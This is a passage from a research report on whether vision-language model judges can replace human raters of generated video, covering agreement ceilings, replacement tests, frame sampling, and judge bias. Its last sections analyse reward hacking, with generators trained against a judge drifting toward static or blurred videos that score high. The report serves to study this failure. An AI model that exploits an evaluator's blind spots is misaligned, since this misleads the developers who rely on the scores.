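The last column assumes that the correlations are with the average of the four ratings per video. That seems likely, because the correlation of 0.72 for actions would be well above the ceiling of 0.61 for a single rating. The judge's correlations for imaging quality and actions are nearly the same, but the judge comes closer to the ceiling on actions, where people disagreed most. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the judge's poor result on motion.

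Reliability also depends on how much the videos differ in quality. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, reliability is 1/1.81, or 0.55. If the same raters then score newer generators whose videos are all fairly good, and the standard deviation of true scores is only 0.5, reliability falls to 0.25/1.06, or 0.24. A perfect judge's correlation with single ratings then drops from 0.74 to 0.49, and its correlation with averages of five ratings drops from 0.93 to 0.78. A judge's correlation with raters can therefore fall from one year to the next even if neither has become less accurate.

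Percentages have a ceiling too. In Kim and colleagues' test, two people agreed with each other 71.1% of the time. This is a cautious estimate of the ceiling, because a perfect judge, one that always gives the answer most people would give, could match individuals more often than they match each other. If every pair of videos is equally hard, each person must give the majority answer about 82.5% of the time, since $0.825^2 + 0.175^2 \approx 0.711$, and a perfect judge would match individuals at that rate. If people instead always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the others, a perfect judge would match them only 71.1% of the time. The ceiling lies between these two figures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 66.2% on the same pairs is below both.

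Some protocols make it impossible to estimate a ceiling. For the 400 videos in FVBench, FVScore's own benchmark, two annotators had to agree on each score before recording it, and a third reviewed the result. Discussion may have produced better scores, but it left no independent ratings to compare. FVScore, running on Gemini 3 Flash, has a correlation of 0.56 with these scores for physical common sense, and there is no way to tell how much of the gap from a perfect correlation is due to the annotators.

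### The alternative annotator test

If an automated judge matches people as well as they match one another, a developer who replaces one of her raters with it would seem to lose nothing. Do and colleagues used this test to choose a model to compare written reports about videos. In 150 comparisons, each annotator matched the majority of the other two 80.0% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the annotators' majority 79.0% of the time. The gap was larger on one criterion, completeness, where people reached 87.7% and Gemini 80.8%. Gemini also had a slightly easier standard to meet, because a majority of three people is less noisy than the verdict of two.

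Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the idea into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, which here would be videos.

1. Leave out one rater and use the others as the reference.
2. For each video, measure how close the judge's rating is to the ratings of the remaining people, and do the same for the excluded rater. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean squared difference. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer.
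3. Compute $\rho^f$, the share of videos on which the judge is at least as close as the excluded rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the excluded rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that the judge is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several related tests.
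6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that the judge gives a video 4, the excluded rater gives it 2, and the three remaining raters give it 3, 4 and 4. The judge's distance from the remaining raters is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, and the excluded rater's is $\sqrt{9/3}$, or 1.73, so the judge is closer on this video. Suppose also that over 100 videos the judge is closer on 40, the excluded rater is closer on 30, and they tie on 30. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.70 and $\rho^h$ is 0.60. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the one-sided p-value is about 0.009, and the judge beats this rater if the result survives the correction. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the p-value is about 0.12 and the judge fails, so the outcome can depend on the $\varepsilon$ that the researcher picks.

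Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets of text and images, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The results were less favorable in a newer version by Omar and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

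The original test requires the same people to rate every item. Large video studies often can't meet this condition. Only three of the seven WorldJen annotators compared all 750 pairs, and *Video-Bench* drew four raters per video from its pool of ten. Omar and colleagues therefore repeatedly draw a random sample of items with a few human ratings for each, replace one rating per item with the model's, and compute Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if it is very likely that the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than 10%. They recommend the test only where alpha between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgement for a model to preserve. WorldJen's alpha of 0.273 is slightly above this threshold.

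Noisy human ratings make these tests easier to pass. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that when people disagree on many items, automated labels can seem to match the human majority as well as people match each other. On items that people labelled consistently, the automated labels did much worse than people did.

Suppose that people choose at random on nine out of ten pairs, and that on the tenth they agree with one another 95% of the time but with the judge only 80% of the time. Overall, people agree with one another on 54.5% of pairs and with the judge on 53%. The difference looks negligible, even though the judge is clearly worse on the only pairs that carry information. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with consistent and inconsistent human labels, and replacement tests on video ratings should probably do the same.

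### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Even a judge that passes the alternative annotator test on clear-cut videos may be a poor replacement for a group of people. The test compares the judge with one rater at a time, but developers use averages, which reduce the effect of raters' independent errors. Averaging does not reduce a judge's bias in this way, because the bias is the same on every video that triggers it.

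Suppose each human rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The judge has a random error of only 0.3, but it adds 0.4 points to every video from generator A because of the glossy look. Its typical error on A's videos is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.5, much smaller than a person's, so it would very probably pass the test.

Now suppose A is truly 0.2 points worse than generator B, and a developer rates 200 videos from each. With one human rating per video, A scores 0.2 points lower on average, with a standard error of $0.9\sqrt{2/200}$, or 0.09, so B gets the higher score about 99% of the time. The judge scores A 0.2 points higher on average, with a standard error of only 0.03, so it is almost certain to favor the wrong generator. Rating more videos would reduce the standard error without correcting the ranking.

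Running the same judge several times doesn't help much, because repeated runs share its bias. In three identical runs on imaging quality, GPT-4o gave 67% of the *Video-Bench* videos the same score every time. Agreement (alpha) was 0.867 between the runs but 0.61 between the judge and people. Most of the judge's disagreement with the raters therefore didn't come from random variation between runs, and averaging the runs would not have removed it.

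Groups of people are not free of bias, though. Raters who watch at normal speed may all miss the same brief artefact, and raters from one country or profession may share tastes. If each rater's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two raters' errors have correlation $c$, the average of $n$ raters has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, five raters have an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 if they were independent. Hiring more raters from the same pool cannot bring the error below 0.40, because it does not remove the bias they share. If that bias favours generator A, the human ranking will also be wrong.

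Which is worse depends on how strong the shared biases are, and alpha can't measure them. When two raters make the same mistake, their agreement raises alpha, and the mistake becomes part of the "true score" in the ceiling calculation. For the same reason, replacement tests can't distinguish a judge that avoids individual raters' mistakes from one that has learned a bias many raters share. Either could explain why, in many of the cases where a model passed Omar and colleagues' test, replacing a person with it increased agreement. Using several groups of raters or several judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

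### When the judge claims to be right

*Video-Bench* makes the stronger claim, in its abstract, that its GPT-4o judge is consistently more objective and accurate than people when the two disagree. If so, much of the disagreement in the benchmark's own results would count in the judge's favour.

The direct evidence is two clips that each got a human score of 3, the highest on this scale, and a 2 from GPT-4o. One came from the prompt "Skis" but showed a snowboard. The other came from a prompt for a person air drumming but showed someone playing a real drum kit. GPT-4o's score seems more accurate in both cases. But these examples are hand-picked, and *Video-Bench* doesn't report how often GPT-4o was right across all the videos where the two scores differed.

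The correct score is uncertain even for the snowboard. The guidelines give a 1 to objects that "fail to match the specified objects in the prompt", which arguably applies to a snowboard. If so, both scores were too high, though the judge's was closer.

In *Video-Bench*, the judge's average score was higher than the human average on eight of the nine qualities, including by 0.22 points for whether the action matched the prompt, and lower only for motion effects. These figures suggest that the judge was more lenient than people on most qualities, although the paper also describes it as stricter. The two clips, which the judge scored lower than the raters did, are therefore not typical of how their scores differed.

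For overall consistency between video and prompt, alpha was 0.47 between people and 0.50 between people and the judge. *Video-Bench* takes this as a sign that the judge reduces the raters' bias towards attractive videos. If alpha behaves like a correlation, these figures do suggest that the judge's ratings reflect what raters have in common slightly better than a single person's do, since $0.50/\sqrt{0.47}$ is 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one rater. The difference is small, and a judge could produce it just by being less erratic. If most raters favour attractive videos, that preference is part of what they have in common, and a judge that shares it would also agree with them well.

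Settling the claim would take a standard independent of both sets of scores. Researchers could randomly sample videos where the judge and the raters differ by at least one point. Adjudicators with the relevant knowledge would check each clip frame by frame, using definitions fixed in advance and without seeing either score. Researchers could then count how often the judge was right, how often the raters were, and how often neither was. Videos with a deliberately planted defect (known-answer tests) could provide such a standard without adjudicators. Aesthetic quality may have no correct score, because a rater can consider more than one score reasonable (rating indeterminacy).

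Without a third standard, even a perfect judge would get no credit for being right where the raters are wrong. Suppose that 100 pairs of videos each have a correct answer and the human majority is wrong on 12 of them:

| | Correct answers | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100 | 88% |
| Judge that copies the majority | 88 | 100% |
| Judge that repeats the majority's 12 errors and adds 12 of its own | 76 | 88% |

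If judges are scored only by their agreement with human raters, the perfect judge scores no higher than the worst of the three, and the judge that copies the majority scores highest. When a judge is more accurate than its raters, its correct disagreements with them count as errors. A developer who selects judges by agreement would therefore pass over the perfect one, and this mistake becomes more likely as judges approach human accuracy.

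Experts may know more than the first raters, and their verdicts are useful if they make different errors. But someone still has to decide whether the experts are right, and checking whether they agree with one another raises the same problem. For a factual question, a measurement or a defect deliberately put in the video can settle who is right. If a developer only wants to know which video people prefer, the raters are enough, provided they resemble her intended audience.

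## What video judges miss and where their accuracy fails to carry over

The third premise of the argument for replacing human raters is that an automated judge that agrees with them on some kinds of video will also agree with them on new kinds. Developers constantly rely on this premise, because they want scores for their newest generator and the published agreement figures come from older ones. A judge that did well on last year's clips can fail on this year's if the new defects are too brief to appear in the frames it receives. It can also misread frames that do show the defects, and giving it more frames won't fix that.

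### From video to frames to tokens

A vision-language model receives a video as a series of still images. Software picks the frames, usually at a fixed rate or at equal intervals across the clip. An image encoder divides each frame into patches and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers. The language model processes these tokens in order, along with the words of its instructions. Every extra frame adds tokens and so requires more computation. If a frame takes 256 tokens, all 240 frames of a ten-second clip would take about 61,000, so most judges receive only a fraction of the frames.

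Suppose that the software samples $f$ frames per second and a defect lasts $d$ seconds. If the defect can start at any moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

$$P(\text{visible}) = \min(1, f d).$$

If a hand has six fingers for 0.2 seconds of a video, the error has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame at two frames per second and an 80% chance at four. A limit on the total number of frames lowers the sampling rate for long clips. In *RoboJudge*, a study of judges for robot videos, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models four frames per second but at most 32 in total, so a 16-second clip would get only two per second.

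Even a frame from the right moment may not give the judge enough information. If one frame shows a glass above a table and the next shows it below, the two frames don't show whether the glass passed through the tabletop or someone carried it around the edge. To count three bounces, the judge needs a frame of each bounce and one from each gap between them.

### Lost evidence and misread evidence

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions, each about a very short event in a single video. Models had to say, for example, how many times something happened or which way an object moved after an impact. Annotators rejected questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the key moment. In a sample of 300 videos, half of these moments lasted 0.54 seconds or less. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the best model, Seed-2.0-Pro,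 answered 39.6% of the full set correctly.

Most of the videos are real footage, games or screen recordings, and the models answered questions instead of rating quality. But a judge also needs to notice when a ball bounces in the wrong direction. The models did even worse on the 79 AI-generated clips, which test for visual artefacts. They averaged 11.9%, compared with 66.7% for the people who answered a sample of these questions.

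More frames helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of questions correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five and 36.6% at sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% at one to 25.7% at sixteen, even though its frame limit also rose from 64 to 128.

To test whether models fail because the sampled frames omit evidence or because the models misread it, Liu and colleagues had two annotators inspect the exact frames that the models received for 300 questions. The frames showed 42% to 44% of the events needed for the answers at one frame per second, and 90% to 97% at eight. At the higher rate, the four open models in this check had enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but they answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly. Each model therefore got at least 190 questions wrong despite having enough evidence, while at most 22 questions lacked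 some of the evidence. The annotators knew the correct answers, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large.

The models also made limited use of frame order. Shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 27.3% to 19.4%, but InternVL3.5-30B's only from 17.8% to 15.4%. It made no clear difference on questions about whether something happened at all. A judge that ignores frame order can still notice an extra hand, but it will have trouble noticing that an object speeds up for no reason.

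Ma and colleagues got a similar result when they varied the frame rate for judges of robot videos. GPT-5.5's correlation with human scores was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight. The correlation for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.363 at two to 0.401 at four, but no further at eight. If the limit of 32 frames applied at every rate, clips longer than eight seconds got the same number of frames at four and eight per second, so comparing those two rates is informative mainly for shorter clips.

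Developers who send a whole video to a commercial model may not know which frames it uses. Seed-2.0-Pro reached 39.6% accuracy with its provider's video processing. With one frame per second and at most 64 frames, its accuracy fell by 15.6 points, which put it behind both smaller models in its family. A provider could change a judge's accuracy by changing how frames are selected, without changing the model's name.

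### Judging videos of robots and hands

Robotics researchers want to use generated video to predict what will happen if a robot acts in a certain way, which could help them plan its actions or train it. A clip in which the gripper closes on nothing is useless for this, even if it looks good. Ma and colleagues built RoboJudge-Bench, published in October 2026, to find out whether existing judges can assess such videos.

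The benchmark has 800 clips from ten generators, each made from a starting image and an instruction. Of these, 464 show robots with grippers, 121 show robots with fingered hands, and 215 show human hands. Annotators scored every clip from 1 to 5 on physical adherence and on instruction alignment. Physical adherence covers whether the hand or gripper keeps its shape, objects stay the same, and contact and motion are plausible. Annotators rated it without the instruction, so a clip of a robot doing the wrong thing can still get a 5 if it is physically plausible. Instruction alignment covers whether the right hand or gripper moves the right object and reaches the goal.

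Twenty graduate-level annotators first practised together in four rounds of 100 videos each. Two annotators gave the same score 32.8% of the time in the first round and 52.9% in the last, when 92.1% of their scores were within a point. For the benchmark, one annotator scored each video, a second reviewed the scores and the written evidence, and an expert decided the final score. This procedure should catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't produce the repeated ratings needed to calculate a human ceiling. The last practice round is therefore the best available guide to how closely people agree.

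Ma and colleagues compared 29 existing judges and their own, RoboJudge-9B, with the expert-adjudicated scores. The table shows some of the results. The first three columns are Pearson correlations, and the last is the share of scores that matched exactly, which would be 20% for random guessing.

| Judge | Physical adherence | Instruction alignment | Both together | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
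| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.626 | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 0.618 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.451 | 0.584 | 0.529 | 30.9% |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.489 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 0.461 | 0.401 | 28.5% |
| VideoScore2 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 28.3% |
| VideoPhy2 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 29.1% |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.719 | 47.3% |

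Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge that matched human majorities on 92.0% of pairs in Li and colleagues' test. A correlation can't be compared directly with a percentage of pairs, but a conversion is possible if both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed. A judge with correlation $r$ then puts two randomly chosen videos in the same order as the human reference with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

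For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives about 65% on physical adherence and 70% on instruction alignment. The videos in Li and colleagues' pairs may have differed more in quality, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who chose Gemini for its 92.0% would have badly overestimated its accuracy on robot videos.

Some of the weakest results came from trained scorers, which depend most on the third premise because they learned from ratings of particular videos. VideoScore2 and VideoPhy2 assess general video, and neither agreed usefully with people on robot and hand videos. Some of the shortfall may come from what the scorers measure. Ma and colleagues ran each scorer with its own instructions and then, for example, counted VideoScore2's score for physical and common-sense consistency as a score for physical adherence. PhyJudge, a scorer built for physical reasoning, did much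 better than either, though not as well as the leading general models.

Designing models for robotics didn't help either. The seven robotics models had correlations of at most 0.261 on physical adherence. A much simpler program reached 0.392 by comparing image features in each frame with those in the previous and first frames. It did better than 17 of the 29 judges, probably because many defects in these clips involve objects that change or vanish.

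In one failure the paper illustrates, VideoScore2 gave credit for completing a task involving a refrigerator door, although the door stayed closed throughout the video. Any sampled frame would have shown the closed door, so frame sampling can't explain the error. VideoScore2 seems to have counted an attempted action as a successful one. In another failure, GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. A judge that mostly checks whether the requested things are present could easily miss objects that should not be there.

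### A judge trained on the same kind of video

Ma and colleagues built RoboJudge-9B by training Qwen3.5-9B on 12,351 videos, most of them generated, and its overall correlation with human scores rose from 0.401 to 0.719. Three models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.1-Lite) proposed scores for the training videos, and annotators then revised their average. People who start from a suggested score tend to stay near it, so some of the models' mistakes probably remained in the training scores. This would not have inflated the benchmark result, because people scored the test videos from scratch.

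RoboJudge-9B's lead over the best existing judges is smaller on each quality separately than on the two combined. On physical adherence, it leads Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.078, so the two may be equally good. On instruction alignment, it leads GPT-5.5 by 0.044, with an interval that excludes zero. Its lead over Gemini on both qualities together is larger, at 0.089, partly because that calculation pools the scores for the two qualities. Gemini is much stricter about physics than about instructions, which lowers its pooled correlation even where it ranks the videos well.

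The test clips came from different recordings than the training clips, but all ten generators in the test also supplied training videos. The 0.719 result is therefore evidence that the judge works on new clips from generators whose videos it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar kinds of video, Ma and colleagues used two other benchmarks.

VideoPhy-2 has human ratings of physical common sense and faithfulness to the prompt for videos of many kinds of action. Only 11 of its 3,397 videos show the sort of task in RoboJudge-Bench. On VideoPhy-2, RoboJudge-9B's correlations with human ratings were 0.346 for physical common sense and 0.572 for faithfulness, well below its 0.645 and 0.775 on RoboJudge-Bench. The model it was trained from had correlations of only 0.179 and 0.412 on VideoPhy-2, so some of what RoboJudge-9B learned in training did carry over to other kinds of video.

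RoboJudge-9B scored a Youden's J of 0.093 on Physion-Eval, a benchmark of 880 videos for testing physical realism, up from 0.056 before training. Youden's J is the share of flawed videos that a judge flags minus the share of videos without flaws that it flags by mistake, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. RoboJudge-9B's score is about what a judge would get by catching 55% of flawed videos and wrongly flagging 46% of the rest, which is too close to guessing for either filtering or training.

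Ma and colleagues then used RoboJudge-9B to rank 17 generators on 50 prompts, without collecting new human ratings. Seven of the 17 had no videos in the benchmark, so the published agreement figures don't cover them, and three of those seven had none in the training data either. LingBot Video, one of the seven, got the highest score for physical adherence, 3.96, but only 2.64 for instruction alignment. It may well make plausible videos that ignore the task, but the judge may also overrate its style, and only human ratings could show which explanation is right.

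Small gaps in the ranking mean little in any case. If RoboJudge-9B's errors on the new videos are random and as large as on the benchmark, they alone give the difference between two generators' overall scores a standard error of about 0.12. The generators ranked third to sixth are within 0.09 points of one another. The gap between first-place HappyHorse (4.07) and last-place CogVideo (2.08) is far too large to be due to random errors. People had also scored videos from both generators for the benchmark.

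### Strict judges, lenient judges and different criteria

Of the existing judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash correlated best with human scores on physical adherence, but it scored 65.5% of the videos lower than people did and matched the human score exactly for 24.5%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.3% of the videos higher than people did, and Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a small model for robotics, scored 85.8% higher. All three had the same instructions to be strict and to reserve a 5 for "clearly flawless physics".

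A judge that is equally strict with every clip doesn't change their ranking, but its strictness matters when a developer discards all clips below a fixed score, or changes judges halfway through a project and compares the old scores with the new. A human audit can correct the shift in scores if its size is known. Correction is harder when a judge is strict about one defect and misses another, because the size of the correction then depends on which defects a new generator produces.

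Cao, Liu and colleagues argue in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (June 2026) that judges also differ in this second way. They had 16 vision-language models score videos from VideoPhy-2 for four fixed areas of physics. In the six models they examined closely, the scores depended mostly on mechanics and hardly at all on the other three areas. A fixed list of criteria can thus make judges look alike by including things that most of them don't notice.

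They therefore developed separate criteria for each judge:

1. The model describes the physical errors it finds in 200 videos in its own words, and a language model groups the descriptions into named criteria.
2. The model scores every video on these criteria, and a regression estimates how well the scores predict human ratings.
3. The language model that grouped the descriptions, which also knows the human ratings, removes criteria that predict nothing, merges those that duplicate one another and adds some for errors that were missed. It keeps a change only if the predictions improve and the criteria explain more than a general impression of how bad the video looks.

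On 100 other videos, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.239 with the fixed areas to 0.315 with each model's own criteria. All 16 models improved, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, rose from 0.346 to 0.484. With 100 videos, a correlation near 0.3 has a margin of error of almost 0.2 either way, so the order of the models is uncertain. However, a gain across all 16 is unlikely to be due to chance.

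Cao and colleagues also sorted physical rules by whether a model's scores for them were biased and whether those scores distinguished good videos from bad ones. All the models could recognise some concepts, but particular models failed to recognise others. Models that judged well overall did not judge every rule well, and the rules a model judged reliably varied between model families. A developer whose new generator has trouble with liquids, for example, learns little from a judge's average accuracy across all the rules.

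In these results, general models also do poorly on VideoPhy-2, where RoboJudge-9B's correlation was 0.346. The samples and types of correlation differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, RoboJudge-9B's drop may come partly from harder videos or noisier human ratings, and not only from its specialised training.

### Whether a panel of judges helps

Combining several judges should help if they miss different things. If three judges are each right on 75% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right on 84%.

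*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested a panel that included some poor judges. Several models rated other models' written answers to questions about videos, and GPT-4o then read their reviews and gave a final rating. On questions about social context, GPT-4o alone had a weighted kappa of 0.60 with the reference ratings. With the panel's reviews, its kappa was at most 0.43 on any type of question. Choosing panel members by their past reliability on each type of question didn't raise average agreement to the level of GPT-4o alone.

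Video-LLaVA, one of the poor judges, scored nearly everything close to 4 out of 5, and its agreement with the reference was close to zero. Additional training on video questions barely changed either result. Assessments from poor judges seem to have influenced GPT-4o's judgments. A method that keeps the ratings separate and gives poor judges little weight might have avoided this.

Liu and Zhang's reference judgements also favour GPT-4o. They came from a debate between language models, including GPT-4o, that had the correct answers but no access to the videos. Some of GPT-4o's high agreement with the reference may therefore arise because it helped produce it. The study shows that adding weak judges can make a good one worse, but it is less useful for estimating GPT-4o's accuracy, and the models it tested are now old.

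*VibeVideoBench* provides newer evidence about panels by comparing them with people. Nine agent systems made videos by writing code, and three panels of vision-language models scored them. Two panels received the full video with sound. The third sent visual checks to one model and audio checks to another, so no model had to assess sound it couldn't hear. The average of the three panels ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, but it agreed with people on only 73% of individual pairs.

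Even the rank correlation barely reflects one large disagreement, because only the bottom two systems change places between the panels' ranking and the human one. The panels gave those two, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, practically the same quality score, 3.735 and 3.736 out of 5. In blind comparisons, people rated GPT-5.6 Sol 200 Elo points lower, which on the usual scale means they would prefer the GLM video about 76% of the time. The error remained after averaging over three panels and at least 179 videos from each of the two systems, so the panels probably shared it.

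A judge may also favour videos made with models from its own family, as Cao and colleagues note from earlier research on automated judges. This self-preference is easy to confuse with leniency or a real difference in quality. Suppose a judge scores its own family's videos 0.3 points higher than people do, and all other videos 0.1 points higher. The general leniency is 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 may be self-preference. It may also be a bias towards a visual style that the family happens to produce. Checking whether judges from other companies give the same videos the same advantage helps distinguish the two. If they do, self-preference is a poor explanation, and using a panel of judges from different companies won't remove the bias.

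Agreement between judges can even be a bad sign. The table compares two invented panels. In the first, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, the right choice in 20% of pairs depends on a brief defect that every judge misses, so they all choose the wrong video. Their errors on the other pairs are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 75% | 75% |
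| Agreement between any two judges | 62.5% | 91% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 84% | 79% |
| Highest accuracy with any number of judges | 100% | 80% |

The judges in the second panel agree with one another far more often, but their majority is less accurate. Real judges could share blind spots because they receive similarly sparse frames, or because their developers trained them on similar data. The two judges that gave Huang and colleagues near-identical rankings could therefore both have overrated the same generators. Sending people only the videos on which judges disagree would save many teams effort, but in the second panel it would miss every shared error, because the judges always vote unanimously on those pairs.

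## What happens when a generator is trained against a judge

The fourth premise of the argument for replacing human raters is that a judge will keep agreeing with them once developers use its score. This premise is most likely to fail when developers train a generator against the judge, because a judge can be accurate on the videos researchers tested it on and wrong about the videos that training produces.

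### Selecting for a judge's mistakes

The simplest example of the problem is picking the highest-scoring clip out of many. Suppose people would give a generator's clips 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For 999 clips in 1,000, a judge gives exactly the score people would give. The other clip hardly moves, and people would give it a 2, but the judge gives it a 10 because nothing in it flickers or changes shape. Over all clips, the judge's correlation with human scores is 0.97. A test on 500 random clips has a 61% chance of including none of the nearly motionless ones, in which case the judge would look perfect.

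A developer now generates a batch of clips and keeps the one with the highest score. These are the averages over many batches:

| Clips in the batch | Judge's score for the chosen clip | Human score for the chosen clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Selection works well at first, but a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one motionless clip, which the judge always picks. The judge and its accuracy on random clips are the same in every row.

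Training can search much further than this. Each update makes highly scored clips more likely, so a one-in-a-thousand accident can become the generator's normal output. Training can also lead to videos that the original generator would almost never have made. Nobody has rated such videos, so the judge has to extrapolate from others, and training favours those the judge scores too high. People can exploit the same errors deliberately by altering a video until it scores well, but ordinary training can find them without anyone intending it.

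Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this effect systematically, in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimised against other reward models trained to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold score rises roughly with the square root of the trained model's distance from the original (the KL divergence) and then declines. The human scores in the invented example also rise and then fall. The experiment was on text, and the gold standard was itself a model, so a developer can't use the result to determine how long a video generator may safely train.

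### Videos that stop moving

The clearest measurements for video come from a judge that never sees a finished video. Most generators work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, and decode it into pixels only at the end. A latent reward model scores the latent directly, even while it is still partly noise, which saves the cost of decoding. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, studied what happens when a generator trains against such a judge:

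1. They trained the judge on pairs of videos, one preferred to the other, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The judge picked the preferred video in 76.4% of pairs held out from training.
2. They froze the judge's scoring layers and trained the small generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B to raise its score. A second term in the loss, the anchor, kept the generator close to real videos.
3. They measured the generator's videos at several points with VBench.

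| | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with clear motion, so these values correspond to 49, 39 and 20 of the 72 videos. Imaging quality measures defects such as blur and noise. Subject consistency rose because a subject that stays still looks the same in every frame. A developer who tracked only the judge's score and subject consistency would have seen steady improvement.

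Su and colleagues also found that the judge's average score for real videos hardly changed, from 0.551 to 0.540, while its average for generated videos rose from 0.666 to 0.781. The generated videos had also become more alike in the features the judge uses. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, generated and real videos were almost completely separate, and the generated ones lay beyond the highest-scoring real ones. This is consistent with the generator having moved to a region where the judge had no training examples.

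Other runs failed differently. In one with a fixed judge, imaging quality fell by about eight points in 500 steps, but motion hardly changed. Without the anchor, the score rose to about 0.95 within about 20 updates, and the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. With the anchor, the training score showed no clear upward trend in a run of 2,500 updates. The anchor may therefore slow reward hacking partly by keeping the generator from learning much from the judge. None of these measurements involved human raters, although the collapse without the anchor is clearly visible in the frames.

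Judges other than latent ones can also cause a loss of motion. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), training an editing model on a combined reward improved an automated measure of how well the video matched the text, but cut motion by 61%. *NoisEasier* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it builds each video. Optimising that noise only for a match with the prompt also tended to give overly static videos. Motion is probably vulnerable because moving objects can bend, flicker or vanish, and a still video avoids these errors. Rewarding motion directly is also risky. *GraftOOD* (2026), which uses example videos to counter the loss of motion, warns that a higher dynamic degree, a measure of how much movement a video contains, doesn't show that the movement is coherent.

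Results also depend on how strongly training penalizes the generator for drifting from its original version. Liu and colleagues trained a generator to raise the average of their reward model's scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. In one version, the penalty shrank towards zero at the noisiest stages of generation. On one set of prompts, the reward model scored the trained generator above the original on 88% of prompts for visual quality and 91% for motion quality, but only 28% for match with the prompt. The VBench total, measured on other prompts, fell from 83.19 to 80.90. With a constant penalty, match with the prompt improved as well, and the VBench total was 83.41, slightly above the original generator's.

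Liu and colleagues call the first result reward hacking, but part of it is simply a trade-off, because their own reward model gave the videos a lower score for matching the prompt. A developer could have found this by checking the three scores separately. Liu and colleagues also warn of a failure that separate scores would not reveal, in which people see a marked loss of quality but the reward model keeps giving high scores.

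### Refitting the judge during training

If a judge fails because the generator has moved away from its training examples, an obvious remedy is to keep giving it new ones. In CORE, the method that Su and colleagues propose, the judge's scoring layers take ten training steps on fresh output from the generator before each update of the generator. The judge's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\ell(\hat x) - \ell(x^+)}\right)\right] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\ell(x^-) - \ell(x^+)}\right)\right],$$

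where $\ell$ is the judge's score before scaling to the range from 0 to 1, $\hat x$ is a generated video, $x^+$ a good real video and $x^-$ a poor real one. Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. The first teaches the judge to score the generator's current output below good real footage. On its own, it could produce a judge that merely recognises generated video, so the second term also requires the judge to tell good footage from bad.

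No one rates the new videos. The loss treats each one as worse than a good real video, so refitting the judge can lower scores that are too high, but it adds no information about which of two generated videos people would prefer.

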